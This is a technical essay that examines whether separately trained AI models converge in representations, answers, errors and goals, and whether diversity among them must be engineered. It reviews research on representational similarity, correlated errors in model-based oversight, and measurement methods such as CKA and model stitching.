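# Do capable AI systems converge, and must differences between them be preserved on purpose?

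## The claim and its separate parts

Convergence means that separately trained AI models grow more similar as they become more capable. Two claims about it often appear together. The convergence claim is that capable learning systems arrive at similar internal models of the world because they all learn from the same world. For example, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog both contain information about real dogs. The necessity claim is that differences between AI systems therefore disappear unless engineers preserve them on purpose, and that some systems fail without those differences.

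The word "therefore" joins the two parts of the claim. If models become more alike by themselves, somebody has to keep them different. This matters in practice because organisations often run several AI systems on one task so that one may catch what another misses, just as they send more than one engineer to inspect a bridge. This works only if the systems have different blind spots. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, warns that AI agents built on similar models may agree because they share a flaw, and that real variety among them "takes deliberate architectural decisions".

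This reasoning has a gap, though. Most of the evidence for the convergence claim is about how networks encode their inputs. But most of the harm at issue in the necessity claim comes from shared mistakes or shared aims, and a network's encodings don't determine either.

### Networks, representations and capability

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function. The weights start at random values. During training, the network produces an output for an example from its training data, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. Training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process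 a huge number of times. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting values end with different weights, which raises the question of whether they have learned the same thing.

As an input passes through the network, the neurons in each layer take on particular values. The list of those values is a vector, which is the input's representation at that layer. Similar inputs tend to have similar vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model's vector for "dog", which is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

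Researchers cannot directly compare vectors from two separate networks, because the twelfth neuron in one does not correspond to the twelfth neuron in the other. They compare the relations between vectors instead. They feed both networks the same list of animals, say dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, note which animals lie close together in each network, and check whether the two patterns match. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to the magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Such a match is usually called representational alignment, which is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of AI systems acting on human values.

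Developers train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights using worked examples, human judgements about which answers are better, or rewards for completing tasks (reinforcement learning). The argument from a shared world applies most naturally to pretraining. In post-training, a company decides how its model should answer and what it should aim at, and companies can make the same decisions for reasons unrelated to how the world is structured.

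"More capable" has several meanings in this literature. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) graded image models by how many tasks they could solve from a standard collection. It graded language models by bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of a text using the model's predictions; better predictors need fewer. It also used scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that today's strongest models solve almost completely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly. Other studies use the size of the network or the amount of training data. These measures usually rise together, but a trend found with one may not hold for another.

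### Four things that might converge

The phrase "intelligence converges" can mean that models come to have similar representations, give similar answers, make similar mistakes, or pursue similar goals. Any of these can be true while the next is false.

Two models can encode animals in exactly the same way and still give opposite advice about them. Suppose both place the wolf close to the dog, the cat a little further off and the jellyfish far away. A user asks each model which of these animals a child may safely stroke. To answer, the later layers of each network in effect draw a boundary between safe and unsafe animals. One model draws it between the dog and the wolf, so it advises against stroking the wolf, while the other puts both animals on the safe side and says the wolf is fine to stroke.

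*Agent Embeddings* (2018) describes an experiment with a result close to this. Small networks learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The good networks made different moves from one another, yet their representations were more alike than those of the bad networks. For example, left, right, left, right and right, left, right, left are opposites at every step, but both can keep the pole upright. The result shows that networks can have similar representations and still act differently, but because these networks were tiny and had one simple job, it is little evidence of how common this is. The reverse also occurs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) cite two studies from 2025 in which models behaved alike although their internal representations did not match.

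Similar answers do not imply similar mistakes. If two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 810 questions (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to show why raw agreement misleads: as models improve, they agree more simply because they are right more often. That kind of convergence is harmless. When one model is used to check the other, the 100 questions that each gets wrong are what matter. These could be the same 100 or two sets with no overlap, and both models would still score 90%.

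Two models can miss the same question but choose different wrong options, and comparing their answers would then reveal that at least one is wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore look only at questions that both models get wrong, and count how often they choose the same wrong option.

Goals can differ even when everything else is the same. Suppose one copy of a model is told to buy a used car for as little as possible, and another copy of the same model is told to sell it for as much as possible. The two copies have the same representations, would give the same answers to questions about engines, and overrate the same unreliable gearbox, but they push the price in opposite directions.

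There is less evidence about goals than about the other parts of the claim. *Utility Engineering* (2025), the main report of convergence in goals, assigned each model a set of utilities, which are numerical scores for how strongly the model's choices favour one outcome over another. Larger models had more similar scores. The suggested cause is similar pretraining data, which is a different explanation from a shared world. Two models trained on the same web pages will pick up the same opinions whether or not those opinions correspond to anything in the world. A model's choices between described outcomes may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent on a long task under somebody's instructions.

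The four kinds of similarity may still be related. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations might explain why different language models share errors, and Goel and colleagues cite an argument in the other direction, that shared mistakes can be a sign of shared internal mechanisms. Both causal hypotheses are plausible, but each needs its own test, and a chart of rising representational alignment doesn't test either.

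### When variety is a technical necessity

Divergence here means a lasting difference between models, or between the outputs of one model. The claim that engineers must preserve it as a technical necessity is a strong claim about a particular system, and it holds only if three conditions are all met. First, divergence disappears under ordinary methods unless engineers work to keep it. Second, losing it breaks a function that the system needs. Third, there is no easier way to restore that function than to preserve divergence.

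Variety among AI systems may not disappear by default. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting values. All four classified between 58.6 and 58.9 percent of the test images correctly, and they shared a core of features, but each pair also had features that one network had learned and the other had not, at least not in any single neuron. Suppose a hospital runs three models on every X-ray and sends the image to a radiologist whenever they disagree. If differences like these are enough to make the models err on different X-rays, random starting values already produce the variety the hospital relies on, and it needs no protection.

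The loss of variety may also do no harm. A hospital that uses three models only to get through more images doesn't need them to differ, and would probably prefer consistent reports. Some techniques depend on similarity. Quanta Magazine describes a method for translating one language model's internal representations into another's, which would not work if the two had nothing in common.

The remaining possibility is that variety matters but another remedy achieves the same result more easily. If all three models overlook the same rare fracture, the hospital could train a fourth model to be deliberately different, or it could have a radiologist read a random sample of the X-rays on which the models agree. Gradient Institute lists human review and rule-based checks, along with more varied models, as remedies for shared errors. Kim and colleagues advise anyone who uses one model to grade others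 to calibrate the results against questions with known answers. Adding variety can also reduce accuracy, because a model that differs from the best one available is often worse. Deliberate variety is therefore at most helpful when an easier remedy works, and it does harm when it loses more accuracy than it recovers.

Variety is necessary for an engineering use only if that use meets all three conditions, and the answer also depends on which kind of difference the job requires. The hospital needs models that make different mistakes. Different representations help it only if they lead to different mistakes, and three models with conflicting goals would make a poor panel of readers.

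### How the question arose, and who disputes it now

The modern version of the question dates from November 2014, when Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether two image networks capture the same visual information. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, a technique now called model stitching. If the hybrid still works, the two networks have compatible representations at the join. Li and colleagues named the wider phenomenon "convergent learning" in November 2015.

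*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own incompatible internals, while in the "Anna Karenina" scenario all successful networks are alike, as happy families are in Tolstoy's opening line. The paper's stitching experiments favoured the "Anna Karenina" scenario, at least for networks of the same design.

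In a 2024 paper, Huh and colleagues, from Phillip Isola's group at MIT, added a stronger conjecture, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of things on a cave wall, where the shadows stand for training data. Networks could come to resemble each other without coming to resemble the world. If they all learn from one dataset, they may just be getting better at reproducing its quirks. The group therefore compared image models with text models and reported that the better language models matched the image models more closely. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that the representations they found were similar but not identical, and that systems built for a single narrow purpose might never converge.

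Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the four MIT authors, thinks they are wrong. Koepke, Efros and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the detail within them differently. Maria Brbić's group at EPFL in Switzerland takes a position in between, which it presents as a refinement of the MIT hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the usual agreement scores for chance and found that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

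The argument was still going on in the autumn of 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, both among close neighbours and across the whole representation. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the hypothesis claims agreement by a very demanding criterion, while its evidence meets a much weaker one. On that reading, much of the dispute is about how similar two representations must be to count as the same.

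A separate group of researchers studies monoculture, a state in which many decisions rest on one model or on models that err alike. They focus on decisions and errors rather than representations. Researchers including Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, Rishi Bommasani, and Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have examined its consequences, such as the same person being rejected everywhere because every employer screens applicants with the same software. In this line of work, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models share more of their errors, even across companies and designs. But Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote that study, have argued elsewhere that monoculture can leave applicants better off on average, because those who receive offers have more to choose from.

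The boldest case for deliberate difference, from Hector Zenil's group at King's College London, concerns goals. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) proposes a population of AI agents with intentionally different objectives that hold one another in check. The proposal starts from a mathematical argument that nobody can fully control a sufficiently general AI system, so it does not depend on the convergence claim. In the King's College London announcement, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), Zenil calls diversity "technically advantageous", a much weaker claim than that it is necessary.

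## Why capable learners might arrive at the same model of the world

Two networks can learn different things from the same world, so a shared world leads to convergence only if something rules out the other ways of performing well. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that might do this. Some researchers expect capable models to develop matching representations, while others expect only that the models will contain the same facts.

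### Three pressures on a growing network

Huh and colleagues argue that three pressures push networks together as they grow.

One reason capable learners might converge is that they have to perform many tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can rely on wheels, fur or straight edges. If it must also name breeds, judge distances and describe what the animal is doing, most of those shortcuts fail. Fewer representations are good enough for all the tasks of a general-purpose model than for a few of them. The argument assumes that the remaining representations resemble one another, but even if only ten of a million were left, those ten could be very different.

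Greater size is another pressure toward convergence. If a single best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, while two large networks can both learn it. This argument also assumes that training finds that representation and that networks trained for different purposes have nearly the same optimum.

Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks. Without it, larger networks might instead diverge, because they can fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. Part of the bias may come from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add to the loss. The bias leads to convergence only if the same solutions are simple for networks of different designs, and a function that is easy for one design to express may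 be hard for another.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out that these pressures explain why similarity would grow, but not why a network trained on pictures should have anything in common with one trained on text. Huh and colleagues address the second question with a separate mathematical argument.

### How pictures and text could produce the same similarities

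The argument starts from an idealised world made of separate events. A camera or a writer observes each event. Observation is one-to-one, which means an event always produces the same picture or caption, and no two events share one.

The network in the argument is a contrastive learner, which learns to tell positive pairs of observations, made close together in time, from negative pairs, drawn independently. It gives each observation a vector and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Training pushes this score towards the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive.

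Those odds are easy to work out. Let P(a,b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, let P(a) and P(b) be how often each occurs, and let p be the share of training pairs that are positive. The pair then turns up as a positive with probability p × P(a,b), and as a negative with probability (1 − p) × P(a) × P(b). Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives the best possible score:

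log [P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if they occur together as often, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair. A perfectly trained contrastive learner therefore has inner products equal to PMI plus a constant, if vectors with those inner products exist. Huh and colleagues show that they do when the probabilities vary smoothly enough.

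When observation is one-to-one, replacing every event with its picture or caption only renames the events and doesn't change their probabilities. The PMI of two pictures therefore equals the PMI of the matching captions, and both learners end up with the same table of inner products, called a kernel. Their vectors can still differ by a rotation, which doesn't affect inner products.

Suppose the world has four events, each of which happens a quarter of the time. This table gives the probability that a positive pair consists of the row's event and the column's event.

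| | Kettle boils | Tap runs | Rain falls | Umbrella opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kettle boils** | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| **Tap runs** | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| **Rain falls** | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| **Umbrella opens** | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

If the events were unrelated, every cell would contain 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The kettle pairs with itself twice as often as that, so its PMI with itself is 1 (using base-2 logarithms). It pairs with the tap as often as expected by chance, for a PMI of 0, and with the rain half as often, for a PMI of −1. If training uses two positive pairs for every negative one, the constant is 1. The inner products are then 2 for an event with itself, 1 for two different events in the same group (indoor or outdoor), and 0 for an indoor event with an outdoor one. The vectors all have the same length, and any two are 60 degrees apart if they are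 in the same group and 90 degrees apart if they are not. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on captions would both arrive at this arrangement.

Now suppose the writer uses one caption, "water is falling", for both the tap and the rain. This caption occurs half the time. It forms a positive pair with the kettle's caption with probability 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32, while chance would give 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The ratio is 3/4, so the PMI is about −0.42. The two kernels no longer match:

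| Pair | PMI from pictures | PMI from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle and tap | 0 | −0.42 |
| Kettle and rain | −1 | −0.42 |
| Tap and rain | −1 | 0.32 |
| Kettle and umbrella | −1 | −1 |

The text network now places the kettle exactly as close to the rain as to the tap. A bigger network or more captions would not help, because the captions no longer contain the distinction.

Real observation is much further from one-to-one than this. Huh and colleagues note that words convey a total solar eclipse poorly and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph. They suggest that the information two inputs share then limits how similar their representations can become. In the example, a picture carries 2 bits of information about which event happened, and a caption carries 1.5. The derivation also covers only some contrastive learners and only pairwise statistics,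 and Huh and colleagues offer it as one candidate for what networks converge on.

### Theorems about trained networks

Language models are usually not contrastive learners of this kind, but *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a result that applies to many of them. Such a model turns a context into a final-layer vector f and has a vector g for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of f and that token's g.

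Suppose two models assign exactly the same probabilities in every context. After "The dog chased the", both then give the same ratio between the probabilities of "cat" and "ball". In each model, the logarithm of that ratio equals the inner product of the context's vector f with the difference between the vectors for "cat" and "ball", so each pair of tokens gives one equation linking the f of one model to the f of the other. If f has M entries, M sufficiently different pairs are enough to show that one model's f is always the other's f multiplied by a fixed matrix. This property is called linear identifiability. The requirement for enough different outputs is called the diversity condition, and it is easy to meet when a model has tens of thousands of tokens and much shorter vectors.

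The theorem covers only the final layer, and the matrix may stretch some directions more than others and so change which inputs are nearest neighbours. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. The models' final layers were more linearly related to one another than three earlier layers were, as the theorem would suggest. In their image experiments, linear similarity also rose with the amount of data and the size of the network.

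Models that predict different things fall outside that theorem. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) treats what a model predicts as the main influence on its representation. In this theory, a network learns from the association between its input and a second variable, the context. An image's context might be its caption, its label or a rotated copy. Zhai proved that many common training methods reach their optimum when the network captures the features of the input most strongly associated with the context. Mathematically, an optimal representation with d entries spans the top d singular functions of the operator that links the two variables.

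Two sufficiently flexible, fully trained networks with the same context and d should therefore learn the same space of features, whatever their architecture. But a network trained to match photographs with captions and one trained on rotated copies of those photographs have different contexts, so the theory gives no general reason to expect them to agree, even though both learn from the same photographs. Zhai also concludes that making a network larger brings diminishing returns once it has learned the main features, and that further progress needs better contexts.

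The strongest conclusion is about deep linear networks, the simplest kind, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) proved that two such networks can end up with identical kernels, apart from scale, even when they have different depths and widths and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. This holds for every layer of one network compared with every layer of the other.

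This is surprising because most of the best solutions don't have that property. If a layer multiplies one entry of its output by ten and the next layer divides it by ten, the network's answers stay the same, but the similarities in between change. Noise in training selects among these solutions. Developers usually compute each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. The noise from the batches acts like an extra penalty on large gradients (the slopes that training follows), and in these networks only the matching solutions minimise that penalty.

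This proof relies on none of Huh and colleagues' three pressures. All the competing solutions compute the same function, and the networks have only one task. Ziyin and Chuang also list six things that break the perfect match, including input features that the other network never receives, a transformation of the labels, and weight decay. Weight decay is therefore a possible cause of convergence in one account and an obstacle to it in the other. Both can be true, since weight decay may make networks broadly more alike while preventing a perfect match, but "simplicity" needs a more exact definition before it can predict much.

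### What capable agents must know

An agent may need to predict the world to act in it, however it encodes those predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and show how to extract one from an agent's choices alone.

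Suppose a robot faces a door that sometimes sticks. An examiner tells it to push the door 100 times and gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. Before pushing, the robot must turn left to choose the first outcome or right to choose the second. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome, so its turn reveals which one that is. The examiner repeats this with other thresholds. If the robot switches sides at around 70, the door opens about 70 percent of the time. To choose well, the robot must have information about the door somewhere in its network.

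If P is the true probability, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need such a model, and even a capable agent can fail to model very rare events.

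The original proof assumes an agent that sees the full state of a finite, unchanging environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes act at random. In both versions, the content of the model converges. Two robots could know the same probability for the door but store it in different ways, so the theorem doesn't imply that their representations will match.

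### Which concepts carry over

Models that make the same predictions may still explain them with different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's concept must also be present in another. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who agree on all predictions about two observable things. Each reasoner explains the connection between these things with latent variables, which are quantities inferred rather than observed directly. Alice wants to be sure that Bob could work out the value of her latent from his own, whatever latent he uses.

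Alice can be sure only if her latent meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once the latent is known, neither observation gives further information about the other. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Alice can work out the temperature from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once she knows it, the exact motions of molecules in one portion give her no further information about those in the other.

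The proof works because Bob's latent must contain all the information that the two observations share. Otherwise, it wouldn't explain the connection between them. Anything Alice can read from either observation alone is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent must contain it too. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use one of the observations as his latent, and he would then lack any concept of Alice's that can't be read from that observation.

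Not every useful concept is a natural latent. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is nearly fair, either batch is enough to tell whether it favours heads, so other models of the coin should contain that fact at least approximately. But 1,000 flips are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.713 from one of 0.714, so another model need not contain the exact number. Some situations have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two observations, which is a large part of what a theory of convergence has to explain.

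### Why equally good models can still differ

Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies only when two models give exactly the same probabilities, which real models never do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that models with nearly the same probabilities can still have very different representations. They constructed pairs of models whose outputs grew steadily more alike. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs, a standard measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet the correlation between the representations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

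Linear identifiability doesn't guarantee that models with similar losses have similar representations, because its proof relies on ratios between the probabilities of all possible outputs, including very unlikely ones. Given a photograph of a cat, a model might give "spaceship" a thousand times the probability of "chair", or the reverse. If both probabilities are tiny, the difference hardly affects the loss, but it does affect how the model arranges its representations.

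Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs reached nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. These networks represented each image with only two numbers, which may make such rearrangements unusually common. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which fits the idea that larger networks converge.

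Models can also differ in what they compute. Many different models can fit one dataset equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification when the data and the training objective don't determine which of these models training will produce. Suppose that every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network may learn to tell the animals apart by their shapes and another by the colour of the ground. Both can label every photograph in the set correctly, but the second would probably label a cow on a beach as a camel.

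More varied data would rule out the network that relies on the ground, which is an example of the pressure from many tasks. But that pressure is weak for the narrow systems that Huh and colleagues exempt, such as a system that predicts protein structures or a system that keeps a car in its lane. The world is also too large for any model to represent all of it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for their predictions and decisions.

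### Shared builders as an alternative to a shared world

Models may also agree because the people who build them make similar choices, a possibility Huh and colleagues raise themselves. Many researchers want systems that reason as humans do, which favours human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers also tend to adopt methods that run well on available chips, an effect called the hardware lottery.

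Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks trained on text, images and sound share a structure, but deny that this shows the networks are approaching the fundamental structure of reality. The training data come from people and reflect human senses. Ordinary photographs record the wavelengths that human eyes detect, usually from head height, and recording equipment suits the range of human hearing. Similar training methods may also make networks more alike, because some of them push vectors into the same general shape whatever the data.

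Their most effective example is the dragon. The English and Portuguese words for it have similar neighbours, such as the words for serpent and monster, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Since dragons don't exist, these patterns come from the people who made the texts and pictures, who share the same stories. Two networks can therefore agree without either having learned about anything outside human culture. This doesn't refute the PMI derivation, which applies to any events that occur together, including mentions in books.

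Convergence among AI systems probably comes both from the world they all model and from the data and methods they share. To the extent that the world causes it, better models should agree mainly because they get more things right, and engineers could do little to prevent this without losing accuracy. Shared data and methods may also lead models to share mistakes, but engineers who want variety can reduce this similarity by changing what they train on and how.

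### The same world model with different goals

Two agents could share a perfect model of the world and still have different aims. Richens and colleagues describe planning as using a world model and a goal to work out what to do. The model predicts what would happen after each action, and the goal determines which of those outcomes the agent tries to bring about. An accurate model is equally useful for any well-defined goal.

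In the earlier example, where two copies of one model haggle over a used car, knowing more about gearboxes would help each copy bargain but would not reconcile their opposing interests.

The proof about agents applies to those that can pursue many different goals on request, so we can't use it to infer which goal an agent will have. If goals do converge, something else must be the cause, such as shared training text, as *Utility Engineering* proposed, or companies post-training their models towards similar behaviour.

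### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different observations, and some of them can be tested by changing one part of training at a time.

| Explanation | What researchers should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Many tasks | Among networks of equal size, those trained on more kinds of task have more similar representations |
| Size | Larger networks with the same objective and enough data are more alike |
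| Simplicity | Large networks stay alike even when the data permit many solutions |
| Co-occurrence | Similarity between image and text networks rises as captions become more detailed, up to a ceiling |
| Linear identifiability | A linear map relates the final layers of two language models better than their earlier layers |
| Contexts | Changing what a network predicts alters its features, while changing its architecture matters little |
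| Training noise | In deep linear networks, adding weight decay or transforming the labels breaks the perfect match |
| World models in agents | Agents with different long-term goals in one environment yield the same transition probabilities |
| Natural latents | Concepts that can be read from many separate parts of a scene match best across models |
| Shared builders | Models agree about fictions as well as facts, and agree less when their data or training methods have different origins |

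A shared world and shared builders are the hardest causes of similarity to tell apart, because nearly all existing data come from people observing one planet. Ramidi and Scharp suggest using simulated worlds whose underlying causes researchers know and control. Researchers could generate images, sounds and text from one such world, train a separate network on each, and check whether the networks recover the true causes. They could then add noise to one kind of recording, or remove part of what it covers, and measure how much similarity between the networks remains.

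## Measuring whether two networks represent things alike

Any such test needs a measure of how similar two representations are, and different methods can give very different numbers for the same two networks. Researchers choose the inputs, layers, similarity score, baseline and which result to report. A poor choice of any of these can make the networks look more alike than they are.

### Inputs and layers

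Both networks must process the same n items. Two image networks can receive the same photographs. An image network and a language network need matched pairs, such as the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues used. The result holds only for items like the ones chosen. Two networks that represent a mixture of animals, buildings and food similarly may still represent breeds of dog differently.

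A language network has a separate vector for every token at every layer, so researchers must reduce these to one vector per caption. Huh and colleagues averaged over the tokens. When they used only the last token, they found no strong similarity to image networks. They also scaled each vector to the same length and cut off extreme entries, because a few huge entries can dominate the distances.

For each layer, this gives a table with n rows, one per item, and d columns, one per neuron. The layer's width, d, can differ between the two networks. Nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

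Four measures are common, and they answer different questions:

| Measure | Question it answers | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | Do the networks agree on which items are closest to each item? | Rotation, scale, exact distances, and everything beyond the nearest k items |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Do the networks have the same overall pattern of similarities? | Rotation and overall scale; small directions of variation count for little |
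| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Do the networks rank pairs of items in the same order, from most to least alike? | Rotation, scale, and any change in distances that keeps their order |
| Model stitching | Can the later layers of one network use the other's representation? | Any difference that a small trained layer can undo |

### Neighbour overlap, worked by hand

To calculate the overlap, researchers list each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks and count how many appear in both lists. They divide by k and average over all items:

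overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in network A, and N_B(i) is the same for network B.

Suppose two networks each represent six animals with one number per animal. Network A arranges the animals mostly by where they live, and network B mostly by how dangerous they are.

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Trout | Shark | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
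| **Network A** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| **Network B** | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 14 |

With k = 2, the neighbours are:

| Animal | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | In both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, trout | cat | 1/2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | shark, dog | dog | 1/2 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, trout | dog | 1/2 |
| Trout | shark, jellyfish | cat, dog | none | 0 |
| Shark | trout, jellyfish | wolf, jellyfish | jellyfish | 1/2 |
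| Jellyfish | shark, trout | shark, wolf | shark | 1/2 |

The average share is 5/12, or 0.42, barely above the 0.40 expected by chance. If B's positions were shuffled among the animals, each of A's neighbours would have a 2 in 5 chance of also being one of B's. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), so with 1,024 items and k = 10 it is only about 0.01.

Moving all three sea animals 1,000 units further from the land animals in network A would not change the overlap. Huh and colleagues wanted a score that ignores such changes, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They had tried CKA before and found only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same kind. Choosing a score after seeing which one shows a trend makes a trend easier to find, but they also published results for several other scores.

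### Scores that use every pair of items

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. The calculation starts by subtracting each neuron's average over all items. Let K_ij then be the inner product of items i and j in network A, and L_ij the same in network B. CKA measures how closely the two tables of inner products match:

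CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The sums run over all i and j. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. For the six animals, subtracting the averages (7 and 6) leaves −7, −6, −4, 3, 5 and 9 in network A, and −3, 2, −4, −6, 3 and 8 in network B. With one number per item, CKA is the squared correlation between these lists, which is 94² / (216 × 138) = 0.30. Moving the sea animals 1,000 units away in network A would reduce CKA to 0.12.

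CKA gives more weight to directions along which the items vary a lot, so agreement on a few of these directions can produce a high score. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image networks trained from different random starting values on photographs from ten classes. In a layer of 64 neurons near the output, the networks shared only about ten directions. A high CKA score in such a layer may mostly reflect both networks' ability to separate the ten classes.

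A more tolerant score might ignore every reversible linear change, including stretching, because the next layer of a network could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score fails if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are items. With that many dimensions, a linear map can usually turn any arrangement of the items into any other, so they receive the same score.

They also tested the methods on ten image networks they had trained with the same design. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that ignores reversible linear changes, did so 1.4 and 10.6 percent of the time. The methods differed much less on transformers, the design behind today's language models.

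RSA comes from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that it describes a representation by the distances between responses to different stimuli, so researchers can use it to compare brains, models and even species. They calculate the distance between every pair of items in each network, rank the distances, and correlate the ranks:

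RSA = correlation(rank(D_A), rank(D_B))

D_A and D_B are the lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances for networks A and B. For the six animals, each list has 15 distances, and the ranks in the two lists correlate at 0.22.

The three scores for the animals are therefore 0.42, 0.30 and 0.22. If the animals were shuffled, the scores would average 0.40, 0.20 and 0. The overlap is the highest of the three but also the closest to its chance level, so raw values from different scores can't be compared.

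Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap considers only close neighbours and disregards distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these two differences with a score that covers the whole representation but disregards distances. For each network, it joins all the items by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then calculates the share of links that the two trees have in common. In the example, the trees share three of their five links (dog–wolf, cat–trout and shark–jellyfish), which gives a score of 0.60, against 0.33 by chance. A stricter version gives less credit for a shared link if its length differs between the networks.

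### Model stitching

Stitching makes a hybrid from network A's early layers and network B's later ones. Researchers train only the joining layer s, usually a linear map, and freeze the rest:

stitched(x) = B_late(s(A_early(x)))

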